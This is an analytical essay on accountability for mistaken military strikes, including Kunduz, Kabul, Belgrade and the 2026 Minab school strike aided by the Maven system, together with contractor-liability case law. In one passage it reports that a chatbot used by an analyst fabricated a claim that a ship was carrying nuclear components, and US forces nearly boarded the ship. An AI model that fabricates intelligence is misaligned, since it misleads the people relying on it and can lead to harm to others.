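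The penalties were administrative. US Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) says that Campbell dealt with 12 people and that General Joseph Votel, then head of US Special Operations Command, considered the cases of five. Together they dealt with 16 people, because one officer is in both groups. Campbell removed him from command and sent him home, where Votel also considered his case. Other measures included reprimands, formal counselling, retraining and a review of whether three of the aircrew should keep their flight certification. Central Command noted that a reprimand can block an officer's promotion.

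The 16 included a general. A senior American official told Dawn that he had two stars. The penalties therefore reached a higher rank than in the earlier mistaken bombings or the Patriot shootdowns. But Central Command redacted the names and did not say what the general had done wrong or which penalty he received, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was punished more severely than the crew.

The commanders treated equipment failures, including the loss of the crew's radio, as a mitigating factor. That is fair to the crew, but it raises the question of whether the people who let a gunship depend on a radio link for its list of protected places were also responsible. Votel said the crew lacked the list because of the hurried launch, the Press Herald reported. But urgent launches are common in war, and commanders could have stored the list on board in advance. After the strike, Campbell had the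 no-strike database loaded into aircraft systems before take-off.

### Kabul: eight hours of video

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the regional branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Intelligence warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Three days later, a white Corolla stopped at a place that analysts had linked to the group, and American drones followed it for about eight hours.

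The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts watching the video thought he and his passengers were loading explosives, but the containers held water. When he pulled into the courtyard of his home, a drone fired a missile that killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called it a "righteous strike". The Pentagon admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after The New York Times published evidence that Ahmadi was an aid worker.

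The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He attributed the deaths to "execution errors", combined with confirmation bias and communication failures. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It differs from automation bias because the belief need not come from a machine. Here it came from the analysts, who labeled Ahmadi a bomber and then took his ordinary errands on the video as further evidence.

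The first clue, a white Corolla, was weak evidence because white Corollas are among the most common cars in Kabul. If 1,000 were on the road that day and one carried a bomb, the description alone would give any particular one a one in 1,000 chance of being the right car. The stop at the suspicious address made Ahmadi's car a better candidate, but everything that followed depended on how reliable the information about that address was. Eight hours of surveillance could not correct the mistake while analysts assumed that the driver was a terrorist and tried to work out what he was planning.

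Said also found that the video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch. He stressed that the child was easy to miss in real time, although visible to a viewer who knew where to look. This is a reasonable defence of whoever was watching the screen, but less so of the procedure, which gave no one the specific job of looking for evidence against the strike. Said recommended adding a person or team to do that job and challenge the others' assumptions.

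The officer who investigated the Kabul strike left discipline to the chain of command. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, had publicly taken full responsibility for the strike. He and the head of US Special Operations Command then recommended no punishment for anyone, and Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, accepted their advice in December 2021. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said that the deaths resulted from a breakdown in process and not from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

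The absence of a legal violation cannot by itself explain this decision. The CIA had punished people for poor work without accusing them of crimes, and some of the Kunduz measures, such as counselling and retraining, do not require a finding of illegality. The better argument for leniency is that many people each made small mistakes under the threat of another bombing, so no single failure was serious enough to punish. If so, the main failure was how commanders organised the work, and it is hard to see why Kirby ruled out poor leadership.

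### Can armed forces investigate themselves?

Critics object that the organisation responsible for a mistaken strike should not also decide who was at fault. MSF called the Kunduz attack a war crime and demanded an independent investigation, which the Pentagon refused. China rejected the American account of the Belgrade bombing and asked for a fuller inquiry. Critics worry that investigators may hide embarrassing facts, and that commanders may choose a lenient standard or avoid investigating anyone above a certain rank.

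The military replies that its own investigators have the expertise and access that outsiders lack. For Kunduz, it brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to provide an objective view. Their team visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses and had full access to classified information. Central Command also noted that the commanders who chose the penalties had long experience of military justice and received advice from military lawyers.

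This reply is fairly persuasive about the facts. A team that wanted to protect the military is unlikely to have helped Campbell conclude that American personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, or to have revealed that the hospital was on the no-strike list. In the Kabul case, Said also pointed out the child on the video. But that case also shows that an armed force can be confidently wrong at first, and that reporters without classified access can help correct it.

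In the Belgrade case, China argued that it was hard to believe that several people had neglected their duties and that every level of review had missed the error. The reviews relied on the same databases, so a single outdated address could cause all of them to miss it. Their joint failure is therefore less suspicious than it would be if they had been independent. A New York Times investigation found no evidence that the bombing was deliberate, although In These Times (2000) argued that the article's details left room for doubt about the official account.

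The reply is much weaker on discipline. Campbell ordered the Kunduz investigation, approved its findings and decided the penalties for 12 of the people involved. He also revised the tactical directive and targeting procedures for his command. If the old versions had contributed to the mistake, he would have had to find fault with his own headquarters. McKenzie was in a similar position when he recommended that nobody be punished for the Kabul strike. Bringing in generals from elsewhere to collect evidence does not make the final decision independent, though neither man necessarily acted in bad faith.

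Secrecy does not rule out outside scrutiny. After the Belgrade bombing, House intelligence committee staff examined the original targeting documents and interviewed the CIA officer who had raised doubts and the officers he had telephoned. The committee protected classified details by keeping names out of its public hearing. But it left individual responsibility for CIA director George Tenet to decide, although his agency had made the first mistake.

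An outside prosecutor might not have gone further. A committee at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reviewed NATO's bombing campaign and advised against opening an investigation because it thought that either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence for charges. The tribunal's prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, accepted this advice in June 2000, as Amnesty International noted. A criminal court also considers a narrower question than a disciplinary board does, so it could have cleared everyone involved in the embassy bombing without deciding whether a manager should have kept the databases up to date.

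## AI target recommendation in use: the Minab school strike and the earlier record

CIA staff put together a single target file by hand before the Belgrade bombing. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System. The strikes hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, and most of those killed there were children.

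The Pentagon had still not published its investigation by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war's use of automation in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so it is less certain than the findings on Belgrade or Kunduz.

### The attack on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Some pupils were officers' children, and others came from local families. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff in Minab phoned parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, collected accounts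 that put the first explosion at 11:16 or 11:20 and the second very soon after. Reports differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school.

The casualty figures differ only slightly. Iranian state media reported 168 dead. In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered the number to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars does not accept a government's count without independent sources. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and thinks the total could be as high as 168.

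President Donald Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school, and in the summer he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Strong evidence contradicts him. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, writes that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, notes that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war. Washington came closest to an admission in May, when Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026).

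### How the school kept its military label

American databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Torpey's article describes a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which used information from officials involved in the Pentagon's review and commercial satellite images. The images suggest that by 2017 walls divided the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

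An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. These reports support each other, although the reporters may have relied on some of the same officials.

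The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB and its automated replacement, MARS, which is years behind schedule. GAO warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies, so the danger was known, as it had been at the CIA before Belgrade.

Old satellite images do not fully explain the mistake. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. A commercial satellite had already photographed the playground in 2018, so an analyst who looked for signs of a school could have found them, unless the military's image was much worse than the commercial one.

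A current no-strike list might have caught the error. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that officials knew the list was out of date. He said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped the center's work on updating it by cutting staff. Bryant is not a neutral witness, since he lost colleagues and a programme to those cuts, but Torpey's report of the staff numbers supports him.

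### A thousand targets in a day

Staff fed the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and the software returned it as a recommended target for the first day. The Decoder reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. How Maven ranked the school, and which part of the software did so, is not public. Officials told Bloomberg that work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours, and that the pace of the opening attack left less time to confirm each target.

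A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the American attack, not the time anyone had to check a target. Because a school does not move, analysts could have examined it in any of the preceding weeks. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a minute or less because they thought a missile was coming at them. In 2026, the US government chose both the date of the attack and the number of targets, so it largely created the shortage of time itself.

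The checks would also have been affordable. If an analyst needed two hours to compare one site with recent images, public maps and other intelligence, checking 1,000 sites would take 2,000 hours, or one working week for 50 analysts. The real figure may be several times higher, but the work would still cost little compared with the campaign.

The military had been cutting the staff most likely to do such work. According to Torpey, civilian-harm teams across the Defense Department had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten to one. At two hours a site, that one person would have needed nearly a year to review the first day's list. The teams' job was to look for civilians, but none of their members looked at the Minab site before the launch. They might still have missed the school if they had.

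American procedure includes another safeguard, an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether it vetted them in this sense. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said that he could already barely find people to do it in 2017. If he is right, the shortage of targeting staff began long before Hegseth's cuts.

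### What Central Command's staff expected of Maven

Officials told Bloomberg that some of Central Command's staff relied too heavily on Maven, and that some users expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. The officials could not explain why users expected this. If the account is true, this was an error of omission in Kahn and colleagues' sense, and the users may have been waiting for a warning that Maven could not give. The tactical director near Karbala had also misunderstood what the system there would do.

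This is the least certain part of the account. No user has testified in public, and the officials were describing what other people had believed. The department may also prefer blaming trust in software to discussing its staff cuts. But the claim reportedly comes from people involved in the Pentagon's review, which had access to those users. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the attack.

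Blame depends a good deal on where users got the expectation that the system checks its inputs. If Palantir's salespeople or trainers encouraged it, the company shares responsibility for what followed. If military instructors did, the fault lies mainly with the command. If users simply assumed that such an advanced system must check its inputs, they made a mistake of their own, although their superiors should have corrected it. The assumption could be widespread, since more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026).

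A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the data in the system, and the job of finding faults in the intelligence, were not Palantir's responsibility. The spokesperson also said that no evidence showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that the government remains primarily responsible for data quality.

Palantir's denial is reasonable as far as the data is concerned, because the company did not write the entry in MIDB and had no obvious way to correct it. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversaw the database, was also a maker, and the database was the part that failed most plainly. The makers as a group could therefore still be responsible even if Palantir was not.

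After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that Minab was not the only doubtful record in the system. The additions also show that the company could build such a check within a few months, but they do not show that it should have known beforehand that users needed one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so they do not get them. On his account, the government shares the blame for the missing check because it decided what to order. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

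### The unpublished investigation

Nine months after the strike, Congress and the public were still waiting for the military's findings. In March, more than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth what part Maven played in choosing the school. In July, lawmakers called for the investigation's release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information. Hegseth said only that he would release the report "when the appropriate time is right", and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months.

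By contrast, the Pentagon admitted within three weeks that the Kabul strike was a mistake. Investigating a thousand-target operation may well take longer than investigating a single drone strike, but that does not explain why a nearly finished report stayed secret for months. Central Command, whose staff had cleared the target, commissioned the investigation and was reviewing the findings itself in the summer, so it had a say in the final version.

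### The United Nations finding of recklessness

The most serious official finding comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. In September, the mission reported that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the finding also covers an attack on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, where 22 civilians died.

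The mission, as Torpey quotes it, found that the United States did not do everything feasible to verify that the Minab school was a military objective, although the building was clearly identifiable as a school. It concluded that the failure "went beyond mere negligence" because the United States was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and was reckless in attacking anyway.

The evidence for the first step is very good, since it was feasible to search public maps and check a recent satellite image. The finding about awareness is harder to assess. If the officials who spoke to the Associated Press are right, the people who developed the target did not know it was a school. For the finding to hold, somebody must then have been aware of the risk in a more general way, perhaps because they knew that the databases were old, that the civilian-harm teams had almost gone, and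 that the attack was too large for careful review.

How much anyone knew about the risk of error could have depended on their rank. Suppose one in 200 sites on the list was wrongly labelled. An officer who approved one target would have taken a 0.5% risk and could honestly have thought an error unlikely. A commander who approved all 1,000 should have expected about five errors, and the chance of at least one would have been over 99% if errors were independent. The real error rate is unknown, but even at one in 1,000, the commander would have had a 63% chance of hitting at least one wrong site. A criminal court would have to decide whether knowing the odds for a whole list amounts to awareness of a risk to one particular school.

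The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran, that fear of reprisals had kept witnesses away, and that the findings captured only part of the violations, as UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026) records. The mission also wrote to Washington three times without receiving a reply, according to Shalev, so it had to use other evidence to infer what American officers knew. The 73 interviews behind the report also covered Iran's violent suppression of protests, which the mission judged to include crimes against humanity. That judgement makes it difficult to dismiss the investigators as partial to Tehran.

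The Defense Department declined to comment on the UN report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". That does not answer the finding, because the mission accused the United States of recklessness, not of trying to kill children. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the mission cannot bring criminal cases, as CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes. The mission's finding is about a state and names no officer.

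### Maven's earlier record: Barisha and Somalia

Maven had contributed to at least one disputed attack long before Minab. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home after his day at an olive press. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, that Maven's software detected their vehicle after the human observers had missed it. The ground commander then called in a helicopter attack. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

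Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The surviving evidence does not suggest a false detection by the software, since there was a vehicle there. The commander needed to know who was in it. Maven may have made the deaths more likely by drawing attention to the van, but on this account a person decided that it was a threat. An accurate detector can therefore add to civilian harm if it finds more things to attack without helping anyone identify them.

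Published accuracy figures for Maven have little bearing on Minab, because the error there was in the school building's recorded use. Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Newer versions may well do better, but even perfect tank recognition would not have prevented the strike on the school.

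Shabibi's article also analyses American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived at the Baledogle air base in December 2017. Its main finding is that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction, and it found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. The second claim is easier to defend, because Trump had already loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, and the looser rules might have caused the later increase. If they led to twice as many strikes and each did as much harm as before, total harm would double even if the software had no effect.

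Counting the harm per strike would remove part of this problem, but commanders may also have started to choose different kinds of targets. It would be fairer to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Only the military can do that, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified. The Somalia analysis can't show that using Maven led to more civilian deaths. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who says that AI targeting has already made war safer for civilians, since the military has the best evidence and has not published it.

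### Israel's Lavender

The fullest account of people approving large numbers of an AI system's recommendations comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

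One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and reviewed dozens a day. According to Abraham's sources, the main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This would catch an error if the software had linked a militant's phone to his wife, but not if a male relative had borrowed the phone or if a police officer's contacts resembled a fighter's. At 20 seconds each, one person working eight hours a day could approve all 37,000 names in 26 days.

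The officers also said that the military had checked a sample of several hundred names before approving Lavender for wide use, and had found about 90% of them correct. If that rate applied to the whole list, some 3,700 people on it were not militants. According to the officers, commanders sometimes lowered the score at which a person counted as a target. The evidence against people added in this way would have been weaker, so a larger share of them were probably civilians. It is also unclear how the people who checked the sample knew who was a militant.

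The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful and within the military's own rules.

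This disagreement is partly about words, since a database that combines intelligence and helps analysts find suspects is a decision aid, whatever the military calls it. The more important disagreement is over what the analysts did. A 20-second check for the target's sex is not an independent examination, so either Abraham's sources were wrong about how common it was or many units ignored the stated procedure. The sources were anonymous and their claims are hard to test from outside, but there were six of them, and they described work they said they had done themselves. The military could support its denial by publishing records of how long approvals took and how often analysts rejected a name.

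Lavender's reported errors differ from the one in Minab. Lavender made new, uncertain inferences about people from their data, whereas Maven, as far as the public evidence goes, passed on an error already in a database compiled by people. If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli commanders also knew roughly how often their system was wrong. Nobody has reported that Central Command had a comparable figure for its target list.

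### An AI error, a data error or a failure to verify?

A clear example of an AI error came to light in the same week as Bloomberg's account of Minab. According to Torpey, a chatbot used by a special operations analyst fabricated a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. No official has alleged that Maven fabricated anything about the school, so the maker of the AI is harder to blame for Minab.

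One way to compare the explanations is to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. The judgements in the table assume the press accounts are broadly correct.

| Change | Would it have saved the school? | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note reaches the target database | Almost certainly | Defense Intelligence Agency and the managers of the unconnected tool |
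| Someone compares the site with a public map or recent image | Very probably | Central Command's target staff and commanders |
| A full civilian-harm team reviews the list | Probably, given enough time | Hegseth and Central Command's leaders |
| Maven flags old or conflicting records | Probably, if users act on the warning | Palantir and the officials who set its requirements |
| Staff build the list without Maven | Doubtful, since the label would be the same | Central Command's leaders |

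The last row is the best argument against calling Minab an AI error, and Belgrade supports it, because the CIA bombed an embassy there using an outdated database and no AI. But this argument leaves out the effect of volume. Without Maven, a small staff might have produced far fewer targets for the first day, and the school might not have been among them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material behind each target, and that faults in a system that does so much of the analysis can easily have large effects. At the reported total of 13,000 targets in the first month, even a process that was right 99.9% of the time would have produced 13 wrong ones.

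A stale record caused the error, so "data error" is an accurate but incomplete description. That description would put most of the blame on the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had been warned and was years late in replacing the database. The analyst who noticed and recorded the school in 2019 deserves little of the blame. Yet any database of thousands of buildings will contain mistakes, so forces have to verify a target before they attack it. Officers who know that their records are old have more reason to check them.

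On the present evidence, Minab was therefore mainly a failure of verification, so the largest share of blame falls on the commanders and officials who chose an attack of this size, cut the staff who might have checked its targets, and did not make sure that anyone else would. Maven made it feasible to strike 1,000 targets in a day but did not require anyone to do so. Palantir's share depends mostly on what it told users about the system and whether it knew they were relying on the system to catch old data.

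The staff who accepted the recommendation may also bear some blame, though probably less, because someone who has two minutes for each target and wrongly believes the software has checked the records would have trouble finding a school. After Belgrade, the CIA's test was whether employees had done their jobs properly. It would be fair to apply that test to these staff, and also to Hegseth and Central Command's leaders, whose jobs included deciding how many people would do the checking.

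## Courts, compensation and the makers of decision aids

Relatives of people on Iran Air Flight 655 sued companies that had worked on Aegis over the mistaken strike, but American courts dismissed their claims before trial. The companies therefore never had to explain in court why the consoles on the *Vincennes* showed altitude the way they did, or who had approved them.

### The Flight 655 lawsuits

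The leading case is *Koohi v. U.S.* (1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The relatives accused the Navy of operating the ship negligently and the companies, which included RCA and General Electric, of supplying a defective system. They argued that both failings led the crew to mistake the airliner for an F-14.

Judge Reinhardt, who wrote the opinion, first rejected the argument that courts may not review military decisions at all. The Supreme Court had reviewed one in 1900, when it held that the Navy must return two Spanish fishing boats it had seized in wartime. Tashima (1989) had taken the opposite view as the trial judge in *Nejad v. United States*, a similar suit that relatives of four passengers brought against the United States and 12 contractors. In his view, courts have no standards for judging whether forces in combat took reasonable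 care.

The relatives still lost against the government, because people can sue the United States only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims arising from the armed forces' "combatant activities" in time of war. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt held that a significant armed conflict was enough. He gave three reasons for the exception:

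- Congress did not want troops in combat to hesitate for fear of a lawsuit.
- War harms so many innocent people that it would make little sense to compensate only the victims of negligence.
- Few Americans would want to punish service members for harm they caused while protecting their own lives.

On this reading, it makes no difference how careless the crew were. Reinhardt wrote that the result would have been the same if they had shot down the airliner deliberately. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit mentioned that the Justice Department had recently told the International Court of Justice that the *Vincennes* was in Iranian waters at the time, but said this did not matter either.

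Private companies do not share the government's immunity, so Reinhardt needed a different legal basis for protecting them. He relied on the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which had allowed exceptions in the Act to block some lawsuits against military contractors. He reasoned that, under the combatant-activities exception, nobody owes a duty of care to the people American forces fire at, and that making the manufacturers of Aegis pay would create that duty indirectly.

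Two of Reinhardt's three reasons apply poorly to the companies. An engineer who designs a display years before a battle is not making decisions under fire, so the fear of a lawsuit could make the engineer more careful without slowing any sailor. A judgment against RCA also would not punish anyone for defending their own life. The reason about compensation applies better. If makers were liable, a family could recover damages for a death caused by a faulty radar display, while a family whose house the same ship had shelled on purpose would get nothing.

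Reinhardt also wrote that nobody had built Aegis to save the lives of enemy forces or people connected with them. That is true, but passengers on a scheduled flight are neither. A system that helps a crew tell friendly, enemy and neutral aircraft apart exists partly to keep the crew from firing at the wrong ones.

### What the 1996 settlement left undecided

The families of the Iranian victims eventually received compensation through diplomacy. After the shootdown, the United States announced *ex gratia* payments, which a government makes without accepting any legal duty to pay. Tashima recorded that the United States still maintained that it had acted in lawful self-defence and that Iran was ultimately responsible. Iran took the dispute to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled on the merits, and the United States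 agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

A government may settle to end a long case or to improve relations, so the payment does not show that the United States thought it would lose. The settlement also meant that no international court decided whether the United States had broken its obligations or whether the crew's mistake was reasonable. The World Court hears only disputes between states, so it could not have ordered RCA to pay. But Iran had made the clarity of the Aegis consoles part of its argument, and a judgment might have included independent findings about them.

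A settlement without findings was probably better than nothing for the families, because the American courts had refused to hear them. It was less useful to anyone trying to prevent similar mistakes.

### The government-contractor defence

The Supreme Court decided *Boyle* on 27 June 1988, six days before the *Vincennes* fired on the airliner. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, had survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed, since it opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded $725,000. By five votes to four, the justices held that state law could not make a company pay for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions were met. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) set them out as follows:

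1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to show that an official, not just the company, considered the feature. The third removes a reason for companies to keep quiet about risks.

The Court gave two examples of equipment that would usually fall outside the defence. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open. If a contract for an air conditioner specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and a state law requiring a safety feature.

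A faulty target-recommendation product could fall on either side of the line. Suppose a company's software recommends striking a school because the building is labelled as military, and gives no warning that the label is ten years old.

| Condition | The company is probably protected if | The company is probably exposed if |
|---|---|---|
| Precise specifications | Officials considered a warning for old records and decided against it | The contract asked for a ranked list of targets and left the rest to the company |
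| Conformity | The software ranked sites as the contract required | The contract required a warning and the software failed to give one |
| Disclosure | The company told officials that the software did not check the age of records | The company knew that users thought it did, and told nobody |

Palantir's position on Minab is that it was not responsible for the underlying data. That would help the company against a claim about the wrong label, but a claim about the missing warning would still depend on what the contract said and what the company knew.

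AI makes the first two conditions harder to apply. Engineers do not write a specification for each answer a language model gives, because the model learns its behaviour from data. An official who approves the model's purpose and test scores may not have considered the fault that later causes a death. A commercial model the military buys with few changes looks more like the stock helicopter. Because models are updated frequently, the version in use on the day of a strike may also differ from the one officials approved.

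The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a company that never studies how soldiers use its product has nothing to disclose. This weakness is not specific to AI. Boyle's father had proposed a stricter rule, under which a company that took a large part in the design would be protected only if it had warned of the risks and told the government about alternative designs it reasonably knew of. The Court rejected his proposal because it would discourage companies from helping with design.

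### How later rulings changed the defence

For two decades, courts mostly applied these protections generously. *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993) concerned Marines killed when an American Maverick missile hit their vehicle during the 1991 Gulf War. Their families blamed a manufacturing defect, which by definition no official had approved, but the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the suit. According to Hogan Lovells (2012), the Ninth Circuit applied *Boyle* in 2011 to block claims over an Army helicopter that crashed in Afghanistan after its engines shut down in bad weather.

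The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the protection in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, a case about a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Fluor provided services on the base, and the bomber, a Taliban operative, worked there for one of its subcontractors. He built the bomb with tools he did not need for his job. The Army found Fluor primarily responsible because it had failed to supervise him as its contract required. Winston Hencely, a soldier whom the blast permanently disabled, sued the company. A lower court dismissed the case on the grounds that it arose from combat, but the Supreme Court revived it by six votes to three.

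Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what it is being sued for. He reasoned that even if the combatant-activities exception can block suits against companies, it protects the military's own decisions. Fluor was accused of disobeying the military, so a judgment against it would not interfere with any military decision.

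It is unclear how much of *Koohi* still applies after this reasoning. The majority did not mention *Koohi*, and the facts were different, because Hencely was an American soldier and Fluor had allegedly broken its instructions. Relatives of people killed in a mistaken strike could now argue that nobody in government ordered the defect in the targeting software. The software's maker could reply that the military decided to fire, and that the defect did no harm until an officer made that decision. Both arguments are plausible, and the second is closer to what Reinhardt accepted.

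In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the officers who had let the bomber onto the base. It might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders, and a jury might have to judge wartime policy. A company sued over a target recommendation would have similar reasons to ask who had maintained the database and who had cut the staff that checked it. Such questioning could endanger military operations, as Alito argued, but it would also produce testimony on how makers, commanders and operators had divided the work, a subject often missing from official reports or heavily redacted in them.

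The government can still stop such a trial by invoking the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold military secrets from a court. Only the government can claim this privilege. After the 1987 attack on the USS *Stark*, a relative of one of the dead sued the manufacturers of the missile defence system that had failed to protect the ship. *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp* (Winter, 1991) upheld the dismissal of the suit because the privilege excluded evidence needed to present even a basic case. The Fifth Circuit describes a second *Stark* suit that the trial court dismissed for the same reason. Targeting software draws on classified intelligence, so the privilege may be a bigger obstacle than *Boyle*.

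### Decisions made long before the accident

Lawsuits can reveal why a decision aid was built as it was, and so can questioning the people who built it. In *Machine Failing*, Ding argues that the way the US military buys and develops software creates the conditions for accidents years before they happen. The military usually uses the "waterfall" method, in which developers settle the requirements first and operators get a proper look at the software only near the end. The Army and Raytheon followed this method with Patriot.

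Ding thinks this causes accidents in three ways. It produces confusing displays, leaves weaknesses undiscovered because developers do not know how crews will use the system, and makes known problems too expensive to fix. Patriot's developers had misjudged how crews would use it. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Running the computer for a long time made its tracking less precise. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it.

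The account of Aegis is the most relevant to the Flight 655 lawsuits. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer in the mid-1970s who had served on ships with similar systems in the Vietnam War, told Ding that he had wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. He also recalled that RCA sent the Navy its requirements document for review, and that the Navy responded with a single meeting of a few hours.

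Jaffe was remembering events from decades earlier, and he had a personal stake in having been right. But after the shootdown, Admiral Crowe suggested a very similar change to the displays. If *Koohi* had gone to trial under the *Boyle* conditions, Jaffe's testimony could have mattered a great deal. The lawyers would have argued over whether a few hours' meeting amounted to approval of the altitude readout, and whether RCA had told the Navy about its own engineer's objection. The Navy's investigation did not take up these questions. Ding found that the official report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never names RCA.

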